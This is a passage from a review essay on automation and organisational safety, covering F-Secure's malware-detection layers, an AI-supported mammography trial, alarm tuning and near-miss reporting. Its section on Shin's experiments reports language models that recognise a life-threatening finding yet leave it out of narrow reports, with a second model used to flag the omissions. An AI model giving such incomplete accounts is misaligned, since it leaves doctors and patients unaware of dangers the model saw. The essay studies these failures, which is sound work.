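*Not statistically significant.

The coding agents resemble the specialists at Moody's, who each looked after part of the rating model while nobody was in charge of the whole, but the resemblance may be superficial. Developers train these agents to follow instructions closely, so an agent that stays within its assigned module may be doing as it was told. All nine agents also ran on the same AI model, so they probably shared more blind spots than nine people would.

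The safety lead's success on the sepsis task still hints that human organisations need someone with both the duty to look at the whole and the power to change it. But once everyone knows whose job safety is, they have a reason to leave it to that person, which was also the problem with the nurses and the pharmacists. Srinivasan and colleagues report only whether any agent in a team tested the program, so their figures don't show whether the other seven coders became less careful once there was a lead.

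## Systems that decide what people see

An extra checker can catch an error only if the relevant information reaches them. The nurse in the San Francisco overdose held half a cup of tablets, and the listeners on the aircraft carrier heard every setting, so all of them had a chance to object. Some machines remove that chance by filtering incoming information and passing on only part of it.

Suppose the chemical plant buys a program that scans thousands of readings and puts the twenty most unusual on the operator's screen. The older controller hid the clogging cooling line by opening the valve, but anyone could still check the valve. If the new program wrongly leaves the valve off its list, the operator still sees twenty readings, with no sign that one is missing. Unlike a wrong action, a wrong selection leaves nothing to inspect, so the operator would have to suspect an omission before she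 could look for it.

A person who decides from information that a system has filtered can reason well and still be wrong. Yet filtering is part of gathering and interpreting information, which many designers consider safer to automate than making decisions. The experiments on the lumberjack effect seemed to support them.

People also filter for one another, as the hospital pharmacists did when they had too little time to review every patient and had to choose. A fair comparison is therefore between the machine and busy people doing the same sorting, who can't see everything either.

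### The frame problem

*High Reliability in Digital Organizing* (Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen, 2019) traces such absences to the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified the original problem in 1969, while trying to get programs to reason logically about actions. They found that a programmer had to specify both what an action changes and the countless things it doesn't, such as the colour of a door when someone opens it. Salovaara and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a program's inability to deal with situations that its designers' picture of the world left out.

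Some programs look for malware (malicious software such as viruses) by comparing files with rules that describe known examples. If a criminal writes a virus that no rule describes, the program finds no match and lets the file through as if it were harmless. Analysts can add a rule for each new virus they find, but there will always be malware that the rules don't cover.

A rule-based program keeps applying its rules until somebody changes them. The human equivalent is entrenchment, in which experts become so used to one way of seeing a problem that they dismiss whatever doesn't fit. Salovaara and colleagues consider entrenchment less absolute, because a person may still notice that something is odd if the right cue or colleague prompts them.

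They also argued that machine learning does not remove the limit, since a learning system still depends on the data and goals that people give it. That argument is less convincing now, because current language models often recognise dangers for which nobody wrote a rule, although they sometimes don't mention them. It still fits the company in the 2019 article, whose detection engine ran on rules that analysts had written.

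### A million samples a day

F-Secure, a computer security company in Helsinki, had about 950 employees at the time. In *Flexibility vs. Structure*, an earlier paper on the same company, Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen (2015) reported that it had about a million data samples to analyse each day, perhaps 200,000 of them malware. People had handled most samples ten years before, but now software examined every one first and passed a small share to people.

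The software on a customer's computer looked up the reputation of any internet address the computer tried to visit, compared incoming data with known malware, and watched running programs for suspicious behaviour. It downloaded new rules several times a day.

Analysts in Kuala Lumpur worked in shifts on the cases that needed a person. If the front-line team couldn't solve a case within an hour or two, they passed it to more senior analysts, and then it went to the most expert team. A case still unsolved after a few hours went to a separate research unit. F-Secure escalated the hardest cases to remove the time pressure on them, whereas many organisations escalate problems to get a quicker decision.

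Escalation works only for cases that somebody or something has flagged. To find the others, the company had built up three layers of work:

| Layer | Who does the work | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Software | Threats that match existing rules |
| Improvement | Analysts, helped by automatic tests | Mistakes the core is already making |
| Anticipation | Researchers | Threats for which nobody has written a rule |

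As a check within the core, F-Secure installed another company's detection engine alongside its own. That company collected its own samples and wrote its own rules. The second engine was just as mechanical as the first, but analysts used disagreements between the two to decide where to look.

In the improvement layer, analysts learned about mistakes from customers, who sent in suspicious files or complained that the software had blocked a safe website. They also searched the logs and watched a live map of the most common detections. One analyst said that if a new detection suddenly rose to the top of the list, it was either a massive outbreak or a false alarm.

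Analysts then changed the rules, which was rarely simple. After complaints about blocked websites, one team traced the problem to some old rules that were too broad but also caught a lot of real malware. The team collected all the addresses that the rule in question covered and found that few customers visited them. It then had to decide whether to suspend the rule and rely on the other two checks.

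On another occasion, attackers were exploiting a security flaw in Flash Player that Adobe had not yet fixed. An analyst asked the shift to add a rule that recognised one malicious file. The rule would protect customers only while the attackers kept using that file, but it allowed some time to write a better rule.

A hasty rule could do as much harm as a virus, for instance by blocking Google for every customer. New rules were therefore tested for errors and conflicts. Analysts sometimes released a rule in "soft" mode, which recorded what the rule would have blocked without blocking anything.

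The improvement layer's analysts responded to trouble that was already visible, so their outlook could become as rigid as the rules. Researchers in the anticipation layer looked for threats without waiting for the core to flag anything. They followed blogs and Twitter for newly discovered weaknesses, swapped malware samples with competitors, and ran "honeypots", deliberately vulnerable servers that attract attacks.

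### Mindfulness in the whole arrangement

No single part of this arrangement meets the definition of collective mindfulness. The core can act on a million samples, far more than analysts could read, but only the analysts can question its rules. Salovaara and colleagues distinguish epistemic operations (finding things out) from pragmatic operations (deciding and acting). Outside the core, software often helped with the epistemic operations, but people decided how to change the rules.

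They matched each of the five processes of collective mindfulness to several of these operations and concluded that mindfulness arises from the connections between the operations. For example, a researcher's discovery is useless until an analyst turns it into a rule, which is itself dangerous unless someone hears about its mistakes. Weick and Roberts had similarly attributed the alertness on an aircraft carrier's flight deck to how the crew's actions fitted together.

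The two papers disagree about whether F-Secure showed sensitivity to operations, which matters for premise 2. In 2015, Salovaara and colleagues reported that they had not observed it, because software had taken over the real-time work. The 2019 article, which added interviews and half a day beside each of two analysts, finds it in the log monitoring and customer reports. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the analysts closely monitored how well the engine was working but not the stream of samples passing through it.

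When the interviewer asked how the response unit learned from problems that experts higher up had solved, an analyst replied, "They don't learn. I mean they don't need to." The new rule handled the problem from then on. This is efficient but worrying, because AccComp's accountants also stopped learning what their software did for them. F-Secure was safer because it employed researchers whose job was to take malware apart.

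The case study rests on 15 interviews and those two visits to F-Secure, a company with an excellent reputation. An independent tester had rated its protection the best on the market for five years in the 2010s, which suggests that the protection worked but doesn't show which layer was responsible. F-Secure released no performance figures. The researchers didn't witness an extreme emergency or compare the company with a rival that had no threat hunters.

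It is still a good counterexample to the strict version of premise 4, because software had taken over the core work completely and people kept finding things it had missed. The company also had some people who handled the material themselves and several checks that did not rely on the main engine, as the weaker version of premise 2 requires.

### Rare failures, slow feedback and no second chance

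Salovaara and colleagues suggest that most high-reliability organisations could use the same three layers, but they note that findings from one company do not automatically apply to others. F-Secure had several advantages that a nuclear plant lacks.

One difference between these systems is the number of cases they handle. Suppose a filter has a flaw that affects one case in 100,000. At a million cases a day, it would cause about ten errors a day. In a screening programme that examines 50,000 women a year, it would cause one error every two years on average. In a plant whose alarm filter handles 100 serious faults a year, it would cause one every 1,000 years.

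Unlike people who maintain a pump, F-Secure's staff also faced opponents who were trying to outwit them. Criminals were constantly looking for gaps in F-Secure's rules, so the staff got plenty of practice with failure and could not forget that the system was fallible. Amalberti's paradox applies to organisations that seldom come near their limits, so it does not describe F-Secure, which was at its limits every day.

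Feedback came quickly but was skewed towards safe websites that had been wrongly blocked. A customer who can't open a safe website complains within hours, whereas one with a well-hidden virus may not notice it. A company that relied on complaints alone might therefore gradually make its filter too permissive. The honeypots and threat hunting helped to correct for this. Even so, Salovaara and colleagues warned in 2015 that failures in an automated core may stay hidden longer than failures in human work, and can spread very quickly once they start.

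Corrections were also easy to make, since an analyst could write a rule and send it to every customer the same day. By contrast, Air France had already decided to replace its airspeed probes when flight 447 crashed, but that aircraft still had the old ones.

F-Secure's tolerance of a first failure is the hardest thing to transfer. The rule for the Flash attack protected customers the attackers reached later, but not any they had already infected. An airline can't learn about a fatal flaw this way. Organisations that can't risk a first failure would do better to borrow methods that don't depend on harm occurring first, such as the second engine and the soft mode. For example, a power station could run a new alarm filter beside the old displays for a year and study every reading the filter would have hidden.

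### AI that directs radiologists' attention

Breast screening handles many cases, but feedback is slow because a missed cancer may take two years to appear. This makes it a stricter test of automated selection. A randomised trial in Sweden produced encouraging results.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women assigned either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

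| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, both screen-detected and interval, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. The detection rates come from the trial's earlier results. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises those results and also reports a 44% fall in the radiologists' reading workload.

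The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the fall in interval cancers was not (p = 0.41). The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial by Gommers and colleagues showed, as intended, that AI was not more than 20% worse, but it did not establish that AI reduces the number of cancers that screening misses.

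The sensitivity figure needs careful interpretation for the same reason. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared within two years. The next screening would have caught some of them, perhaps at a worse stage, and others might never have caused harm. Finding more harmless cancers raises a screening programme's sensitivity even if it misses just as many dangerous ones.

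Much of the gain appears to be real. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, also takes the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so it could not confirm this.

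Radiologists still read every mammogram in the trial, and the AI only determined how much attention each one got. Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* notes that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so the results may not apply to beginners.

Norwegian data suggest how many cancers a stricter filter would hide. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* applied an AI with the same ten-point scale to past mammograms, including those of 1,254 women with breast cancer. The AI gave 26 of these its lowest score. If a programme had let the AI clear such examinations alone, no radiologist would have seen the 26. But 23 of them were interval cancers, which radiologists had also missed, so the filter would have lost only three cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

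The same data suggest that having only one reader for scores below 10 would miss a few cancers. Radiologists had found 69 cancers with such scores, and in 21 of these cases only one of the two readers had flagged the examination. With one randomly chosen reader for these examinations, the programme would have missed about ten of the 949 cancers it found. However, the AI gave its top score to 40% of the interval cancers, compared with about 9% of the examinations without cancer, so it could draw attention to many cancers that people had overlooked.

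Upgrading an AI doesn't necessarily make it better at spotting cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of an AI on the same task. The newer version agreed more with the radiologists, giving the top score to 93.5% of the cancers they had found, up from 87.1%. But both versions gave that score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed.

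A good trial also doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. The AI had performed well on 115,973 past mammograms. When the researchers ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, the data were different enough that they had to adjust the threshold for flagging a case. They found this out safely because the AI, like an F-Secure rule in soft mode, was running without yet influencing anyone's care.

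Hospitals do not always check how well a model works before using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an outside evaluation of a model that hospitals were already using to warn staff about sepsis. The evaluation found a problem that routine use had not revealed. The model scored only 0.63 at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

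### Artificial certainty

A system can also show people all the relevant information without showing how uncertain that information is. Leonardi and Leavell (2026), in *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, call the result "artificial certainty". People see a detailed, polished prediction and take it as a description of what will happen.

*Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) describes a study of two urban planning organisations in the western United States, called Ocean and Mountain in the research. Both used UrbanSim, a simulation that draws on machine learning to predict how a policy would affect housing, jobs, land prices and traffic twenty years ahead, down to individual plots of land. The study drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation. It found that UrbanSim presented wild guesses with the same visual polish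 as fairly safe predictions.

Ocean's planners showed the public 3D graphics, emphasised how detailed the data were and spoke of what "will happen". Their audiences became absorbed in the pictures and no longer saw a need for planners to interpret them. Mountain's planners used ordinary charts, left out much of the detail and kept the public discussion of goals separate from the modelling. People there continued to treat the model as a rough guide and to listen to the planners.

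The study is useful evidence about how confidence spreads, because both organisations used the same software but presented it differently. But they may also have differed in many other ways, such as their politics or how much people trusted the planners to begin with. The study also looked at perceptions and authority rather than whether Mountain made better plans, which nobody will know for twenty years.

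Mountain's planners preserved the uncertainty partly by deciding for themselves what the public would see, and they limited how far lay people could take part in the modelling. One Mountain modeller said of elected officials, "I give them what they want." A planner who withholds misleadingly precise results may also withhold inconvenient ones, and the public could not easily tell the difference.

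Experts can also question the machine in more detail. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied three departments whose professionals had AI tools to help with their judgements. Only the department whose members put effort into comparing the AI's claims with their own knowledge consistently used its results in final decisions. People who have no time for this may ignore the tool, which is a different failure from believing it too readily.

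### Dangers outside the assigned task

Shin's experiments examine cases in which an AI model receives all the information and recognises a danger, but leaves it out of its report because the danger lies outside the task.

Shin combined eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight life-threatening findings, such as air trapped around a lung, to make 64 written cases. Shin gave every case to four models with each of three instructions. The first was to assess the nodule in detail, and the second was to report only on the nodule. The third was to report all clinically significant findings, which showed whether the model could recognise the danger at all. Two of the four models also graded all the answers. When Shin rescored one grader's own answers using only the other grader, the main results did not change.

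As described earlier, the models nearly always reported the danger when Shin asked for everything significant, but often left it out when asked about the nodule. They never reported it when the instruction forbade mentioning anything else.

That last result partly reflects obedience to instructions, so a critic could dismiss the whole experiment. Shin replies that people also miss things because of their instructions, as the radiologists looking for nodules missed the gorilla. The ordinary request is more worrying because it did not forbid anything, and a doctor who asks about a nodule would still expect to hear about a collapsed lung.

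A hospital could easily overlook the problem if it tested such a model only on its nodule assessments. Across the four models, 91% of the replies to the ordinary request contained the assessment Shin had asked for. For the two OpenAI models, about seven in ten replies gave the assessment but did not mention the danger.

The models seem to have left out the danger partly because their replies were shorter. When Shin added a single narrow question to a neutral request, the rate at which they reported the danger fell from 100% to almost zero, and the average reply shrank from 1,770 characters to 189. Adding more questions made the replies longer, and Anthropic's models began to mention the danger again, but OpenAI's did not.

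Three larger models, now superseded, behaved very differently. GPT-5 never reported the danger when the task was narrow, but many of its replies were empty, and only nine cases allowed a comparison for the ordinary request. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases, and still did so in 96% when Shin told it that mentioning any other finding would count as a failure. So language models don't inevitably omit the danger, and the differences may come from how companies train them.

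A second model could also catch the omissions. Shin gave another model 24 of the narrow reports, along with the original descriptions, and asked it to flag any missing critical finding. It caught all 24 dangers, none of which the first model had reported. In 24 similar cases with no hidden danger, it raised three false alerts.

A false alert rate of three in 24 could be too high in practice. Suppose one scan in 100 contains an unexpected danger. In 1,000 scans, the second model would flag the ten real dangers and raise about 124 false alerts, so only about one alert in thirteen would be real. Doctors who see so many false alerts may well dismiss a real one.

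This success also depended on the dangers already being described in text. A person, or in this case a template, had to report the trapped air first. In a separate test, models had to count ribs on chest images to which Shin had added a star or a faint disc. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, though it nearly always did when Shin asked it to describe everything. But the star was artificial and fairly easy to see. A trial run with real findings on X-rays produced similar omissions, but the judges disagreed too often for Shin to give reliable figures.

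### How an omission comes to light

The Swedish trial and Shin's experiments don't contradict each other. The trial tested radiologists working with an AI that could direct their attention but could not hide an image from them. Shin tested models on their own, and the report would hide the danger only from a doctor who relied on it and did not read the scan. What matters for premise 4 is whether people can still reach the original material, and how they would learn that something was missing:

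| Setting | What people can still see | How an omission could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | Any sample, if they look for it | A customer, the second engine or a honeypot reveals it, often within hours |
| Swedish screening trial | Every mammogram | The woman develops cancer within about two years |
| Planning with UrbanSim | The model's output | The city turns out differently after twenty years |
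| Narrow AI report on a scan | The scan, if they open it | A doctor or a second model goes back to the original |

Having someone read a random sample of what the machine sets aside works for common mistakes but will probably miss rare ones, so it cannot fully replace these routes. If a filter discards 100,000 cases and ten of them are dangerous, a person who reads 1,000 at random has only about a 10% chance of finding even one. To be 95% sure of finding one, they would have to read about 26,000, which is much of the work the filter was supposed to save.

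## Practices meant to keep attention on weak signals

Few organisations can have people reread most of what a filter sets aside. Less demanding ways to keep staff alert include returning an automated task to them for a few minutes or planting faults for them to find. According to premise 4, none of these practices makes up for what automation takes away. That may be attention, skill, a crew's shared understanding of the work, or the organisation's ability to act on a warning, and a remedy for one of these can leave the others untouched. Most remedies can also become rituals that staff keep performing and recording long after the benefit has gone.

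### Handing a task back for ten minutes

The most direct remedy for lost attention is to have people occasionally do the automated job themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this over three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation much like the one in the complacency experiments. For the first 40 minutes, all participants were poor at spotting when the engine-monitoring program failed. One group then did the monitoring themselves for ten minutes before the program resumed. In another group, only people who had fallen short of a set standard got the task back. Both groups caught significantly more failures afterwards.

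The experiment ran for only 40 minutes after the manual spell, so it can't show whether the benefit would last a whole shift. If operators needed ten minutes of manual work for every 40 minutes of automation, they would spend 96 minutes of an eight-hour shift working manually, or a fifth of their time. Handing work back only to operators who are doing badly would take less time, but the employer would have to identify them, which is hard in a plant where the automation hardly ever fails.

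It is also unclear why the period of manual control helped. Hancock interprets the 1996 experiment as showing that automating a task turns it into an extra monitoring task rather than removing it. If so, ten minutes at the controls may help by reminding people of a monitoring duty they had neglected, and a simpler reminder might work as well.

A computer could also control when a task returns to a person. In adaptive automation, poor performance or a high workload triggers a change in how much the machine does. The NRC has reviewed this as a possible remedy for complacency, lost situation awareness and fading manual skill. Hilburn cautions that the early evidence came mostly from control and monitoring tasks, so it is a poor guide to harder work such as diagnosing a fault. Returning work to a person when things are already going badly, as the autopilot did on flight 447, is clearly dangerous.

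A scheduled handback avoids that danger but easily loses its value. Supervisors will tend to choose a quiet part of the shift, when a mistake would do least harm. An operator learns very little from controlling a valve that needs no adjustment for ten minutes, though the session will still be logged.

### Manual flying

Airlines use manual-flying policies mainly to preserve skill. In 2013 the FAA issued a notice encouraging airlines to include manual flying in ordinary passenger operations, but the notice had little power over airlines that preferred not to. When the FAA later took its concern about declining skills to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, AVweb's *FAA Wants Action On Declining Pilot Skills* noted that most airlines required automation for almost all phases of flight.

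The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that pilots now spent most of their time monitoring. The FAA agreed to develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual practice, according to 50SKYSHADES's *FAA failing to ensure airline pilots retain flying skills report shows* (2016). It then drafted an advisory circular asking airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand on regular flights, according to AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots*. The FAA published the final version in 2022, but advisory circulars are not binding. The binding American rules, in force since 2019, require airlines to give pilots simulator practice in recovering from a full stall and in flying by hand with unreliable airspeed, which the crew of flight 447 needed.

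There is some evidence that practice helps pilots fly by hand. An ICAO regional paper cites research in which first officers on the long-haul A340 generally had more difficulty with manual flying than those on the A320, who make more landings. But pilots are poor judges of whether they practise enough. In a simulator study of 30 pilots described by the Flight Safety Foundation, about 75% said they often practised basic instrument skills, but average grades were significantly below the FAA's standard for airline pilots.

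These hand-flying policies may also preserve the wrong skill, since Casner and colleagues found that pilots had more trouble with navigation than with hand control. A pilot who flies the last few minutes by hand, in clear weather, with the computer still drawing the route, practises the skill he is least likely to forget. Having him work out the next turn before looking at the map would probably be more useful and no harder on the other pilot. Nobody seems to have tested this on airline flights, and airlines would find it difficult to log.

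### Planted cases and failure drills

Planting cases addresses a different problem, that people find it hard to keep looking for something they almost never see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. With planted threats in airport X-ray machines, screeners see threats more often and learn straight away whether they caught one. Managers can also count the misses, which they can't do with real threats because there are too few.

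The count of planted threats that screeners detect is easy to misread. A good score shows that screeners recognise the threats thought of by the people who compiled the image library. Screeners may also learn what a planted image looks like.

A control-room operator who believes a planted test reading may move a real valve, and one who has seen many may dismiss a real fault as another test. Software companies can take greater risks in testing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes "chaos engineering", in which engineers deliberately cause failures in a running service to test how well it copes and to rehearse recovery. This tests the organisation's response as well as its computers, since somebody has to receive the alert and know what to do. The method suits systems that can tolerate brief failures, such as a website that can lose a server for a minute, but not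 a reactor.

Drills decay when staff know the date and the scenario. If everybody passes every time, the organisation learns nothing from holding another.

### Simulators and events nobody foresaw

Plants that can't cause real failures for training use simulators, which preserve skills and let a crew practise working together. Simulators work well for events that resemble the training. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots familiar emergencies, such as a stall or an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded correctly and in similar ways when the emergencies came as they did in routine training, but their responses were worse and varied more when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. The crew of Air France flight 447 likewise didn't use an airspeed procedure they had practised.

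An event that nobody foresaw is even harder to train for, because instructors can only program faults that somebody has imagined. They can partly prepare trainees by combining familiar faults, as in the Tornado exercise where an engine failed in addition to another system. They can also teach habits that help with almost any fault, such as checking a suspicious reading against an independent instrument.

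Kroll and colleagues suggest the premortem as an easy way to widen the choice of scenarios. In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has already failed and lists reasons why. Because everyone is expected to be pessimistic for an hour, people may mention doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. The exercise may well bring out a danger that a single engineer has been worrying about for a year, though it can't reveal one that nobody in the room suspects.

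### An alarm that controllers ignored

Alarms should reduce the need for constant attention, because people only have to look when one sounds. Rozzi (2015), in *The Organisational Precursors to Human Automation Interaction Issues in Safety-Critical Domains*, traced the history of an alarm that often failed to do so, the one that warns air traffic controllers when an aircraft is dangerously low. The FAA introduced it after an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed near Miami in 1972, and by 1977 it was running at 63 major American airports.

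Air traffic controllers tended to ignore the alarm, even when the danger was real. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, raised this problem in five letters between 1981 and 2006 and made 13 recommendations. Ten concerned how the alarm looked and sounded, and two concerned procedures. Only one, in 2006, asked the Federal Aviation Administration to reduce the number of unnecessary alerts. Yet the NTSB had known about unnecessary alerts since at least 1981. A supervisor told it that a collision alarm, which made the same sound, went off so often that "you really don't pay attention to it 98 percent of the time". At one site, investigators found masking tape over the speaker.

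The two agencies disagreed about what the alarm was for. The NTSB wanted controllers to pass every alert to the pilot immediately. The FAA wanted them to check the aircraft's position first, because needless warnings would teach pilots to ignore the controllers. Rozzi points out that the NTSB was inconsistent. It called the alarm a definitive sign of danger when arguing that pilots should hear every alert, but complained of constant false alerts when arguing that the sound should be changed.

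False alerts far outnumber real ones when the danger is rare, as with the second AI model that checked scan reports. If an aircraft comes dangerously low on one approach in 10,000, an alarm that catches every case but also goes off on 1% of safe approaches will give about 100 false alerts for each real one. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) observe in *Humans and Automation* that designers often ignore how rare the danger is when they set an alarm's threshold, and that false alarms commonly lead people to stop using the alarm.

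### Tuning the alarm, and tuning it too far

Rozzi also compared two European air traffic organisations that installed the same kind of alarm. One, which he calls Alphasky, installed it after a series of crashes into high ground, and wanted an alarm so reliable that controllers could pass on each alert without checking it. Its engineers tuned the alarm at each airport in three steps. They first ran it on recorded traffic and adjusted it. Then they ran it on live traffic without showing controllers the alerts, until there was no more than one false alert a day. Finally, controllers tried it out before any warnings went to pilots. Experienced controllers worked with the engineers throughout to sort alerts into necessary, desirable and unnecessary ones. The tuning could take two years at a small airport in the mountains.

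The other organisation, Deltasky, got the alarm in 2004 as a minor extra in a large software purchase. The contract named the alarm but included no specification for it. The manufacturer reused a terrain map from a weather function, and the map's squares, eight nautical miles across, were far too coarse to distinguish a normal approach from a dangerous one. The alarm went off for almost every landing aircraft, and Deltasky removed it within a month.

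Alphasky's controllers liked their alarm, but Rozzi had no figures for how many dangerous descents it caught. Its success may also be partly due to the organisation being more careful in general. Even with only one false alert a day, the airport in the invented example would have about 33 false alerts for every real one if it handled 300 approaches a day. Controllers might tolerate that because each of them would rarely hear a false alert.

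Engineers can also reduce false alerts by switching the alarm off in areas where such alerts are most common. Rozzi lists cases in which the switched-off area was too large, so the alarm missed aircraft flying too low. The worst known example is Guam, where the FAA had disabled the alarm over nearly all the surrounding airspace to stop nuisance alerts. In 1997 a Korean Air jet hit a hill there on its approach, killing 228 people, and the NTSB listed the disabled alarm among the contributing causes. Tracking only complaints about false alerts would have made the change at Guam look like an improvement.

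### Near misses and what happens to the reports

People can report problems that no alarm covers. Near-miss reporting mainly helps the organisation respond, since the person who saw the event already knows about it. In many places the form itself makes reporting harder. McDonald, Callari and Baranzini (2019), in *A Mindful Governance model for ultra-safe organisations*, studied an airline's ground operations, where a safety report took 15 to 20 minutes to complete and had more than 50 fields, over 30 of which a computer could have filled in. Some staff left reports incomplete, and some problems went unreported.

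The airline's follow-up on the reports was worse. It put solutions into effect through a procedure called "read & sign", in which a manager received a description of the action required and signed to confirm that it would happen. This was a clear example of ritual, because the signature satisfied the procedure whatever the manager did next, and the airline didn't know whether anything had changed.

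*Investigating and operationalising the mindful organising construct* (Callari, McDonald and Kirwan, 2019) describes how the air traffic centre at Maastricht, which handles high-altitude flights over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, reviews near misses. Incident investigators, controllers, supervisors, airspace designers and display specialists meet to work out together what an event meant and what to change. The meetings build shared understanding as well as prompting a response, but they take several busy people off other work.

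Even there, information flowed more freely up to the safety staff than back to the controllers. McDonald and colleagues report that changes to rosters and training had left controllers with fewer opportunities to discuss operations together. Each controller was expected to read the safety messages and learn from them on their own. Automation had not replaced these discussions, so a mindful organisation can lose them through scheduling changes. However, the evidence is thin because it comes mainly from interviews with nine controllers, all with at least ten years' experience, and four managers.

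### Carrying warnings upwards at Novo Nordisk

A warning that reaches the safety office may still not be passed on. In the early 1990s, the Danish insulin maker Novo Nordisk failed to meet American manufacturing standards. *Attentional Triangulation* (Rerup, 2009) examines how this became a crisis that surprised senior managers, although people lower in the company had seen signs of it.

Rerup describes an organisation's attention in terms of stability, vividness and coherence. Attention is stable if people stay with an issue over time, and vivid if their picture of it is rich and detailed. It is coherent if people at different levels and in different departments attend to the issue in compatible ways. At Novo Nordisk some employees were worried while their superiors were not, a failure of coherence that making those employees more vigilant wouldn't have fixed.

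The company then created a group of facilitators, experienced employees who visit its units, interview staff at different levels and compare what they find with the company's principles. They agree on corrections with local managers, check later that these were made and report to top management. Employees can therefore also raise a concern through the facilitators if their immediate boss isn't interested.

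This is a sensible design, and it deals with the kind of failure that delayed new probes at Air France. But Rerup studied a single company, and nobody knows how many crises the facilitators have prevented. Regular visits also give a unit time to tidy up and rehearse its answers. Senior managers can test whether the visits still work by checking if facilitators bring back anything they didn't already know.

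### Mindful governance

McDonald and colleagues want to make this movement of information part of how an organisation is run. Their "mindful governance" model has six principles. The nine Air France reports of airspeed failures show what each would require:

| Principle | What it would have required |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Linking each report to the aircraft, weather and crew actions involved |
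| Leverage | Working out which change would do most good |
| Distributed authority | Getting that knowledge to the people able to make the change |
| Accountability | Showing everyone what those people did and what came of it |
| Horizontal escalation | Pooling evidence across the airline, Airbus and the probes' maker |
| Vertical escalation | Taking the problem up to the regulator |

McDonald and colleagues argue that people who have relevant information, a practical solution and responsibility for the result will feel a compelling obligation to act. This may be optimistic, because a manager who will have to answer for a known problem also has a reason to avoid hearing about it.

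Audits of 375 aircraft turnarounds, the work between an aircraft's arrival and its next departure, provide some data on briefings. Only 57 passed on all 50 points. The odds that the team had skipped its pre-arrival briefing were 12 times higher in the turnarounds with the most failings than in the best ones. Turnarounds that did very badly also had about four times the odds of damage or incorrect loading. Both estimates are very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 2 to 80 for skipped briefings and 1.1 to 15 for damage or incorrect loading. A team that is late may skip the briefing and rush everything else, so better briefings might not prevent the damage, but they take little enough effort to be worth trying.

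McDonald and colleagues had developed their software only to the prototype stage, and they acknowledge that they have yet to show that it works. Their model is a good list of places where a warning can get lost, but it is not yet evidence that an organisation can prevent those losses.

### Whether these practices transfer to AI

Pilots, controllers and plant operators do much the same work every day and know fairly well what failure looks like. This is less true of researchers working on advanced AI, which is a serious objection to copying these practices in their laboratories. A checklist is useful when people understand a process well enough to know what belongs on it. If nobody can simulate the failure that matters most, a drill rehearses a different one. Staff soon notice when a burdensome practice achieves nothing, and they start to skip steps. When nothing bad happens, skipping becomes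 normal. The laboratory then has a written safety procedure that staff routinely ignore, which may be worse than having none.

Kroll and colleagues argue that the lessons of older industries apply to AI despite its novelty. They argue that safety depends on people, incentives and machines together, so a model's good test scores can't establish it. Their main precedent is site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Its central tool is the error budget. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, the company can hold back new features until it is stable again. Managers can override this, but the process is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review.

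This is an example of a software company binding itself in advance to respond to trouble, but it only partly answers the objection. Outages are frequent, easy to recognise and usually reversible, so engineers get plenty of practice with them. A company also can't set a monthly budget for catastrophes as it can for outages because, as Kroll and colleagues note, site reliability engineering accepts a certain amount of failure, whereas safety work tries to prevent defined losses altogether.

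They too worry that these practices can become rituals. They cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't genuine, and they warn that documentation can replace safety work. In their view, a critic needs independence, information and some influence over the decision.

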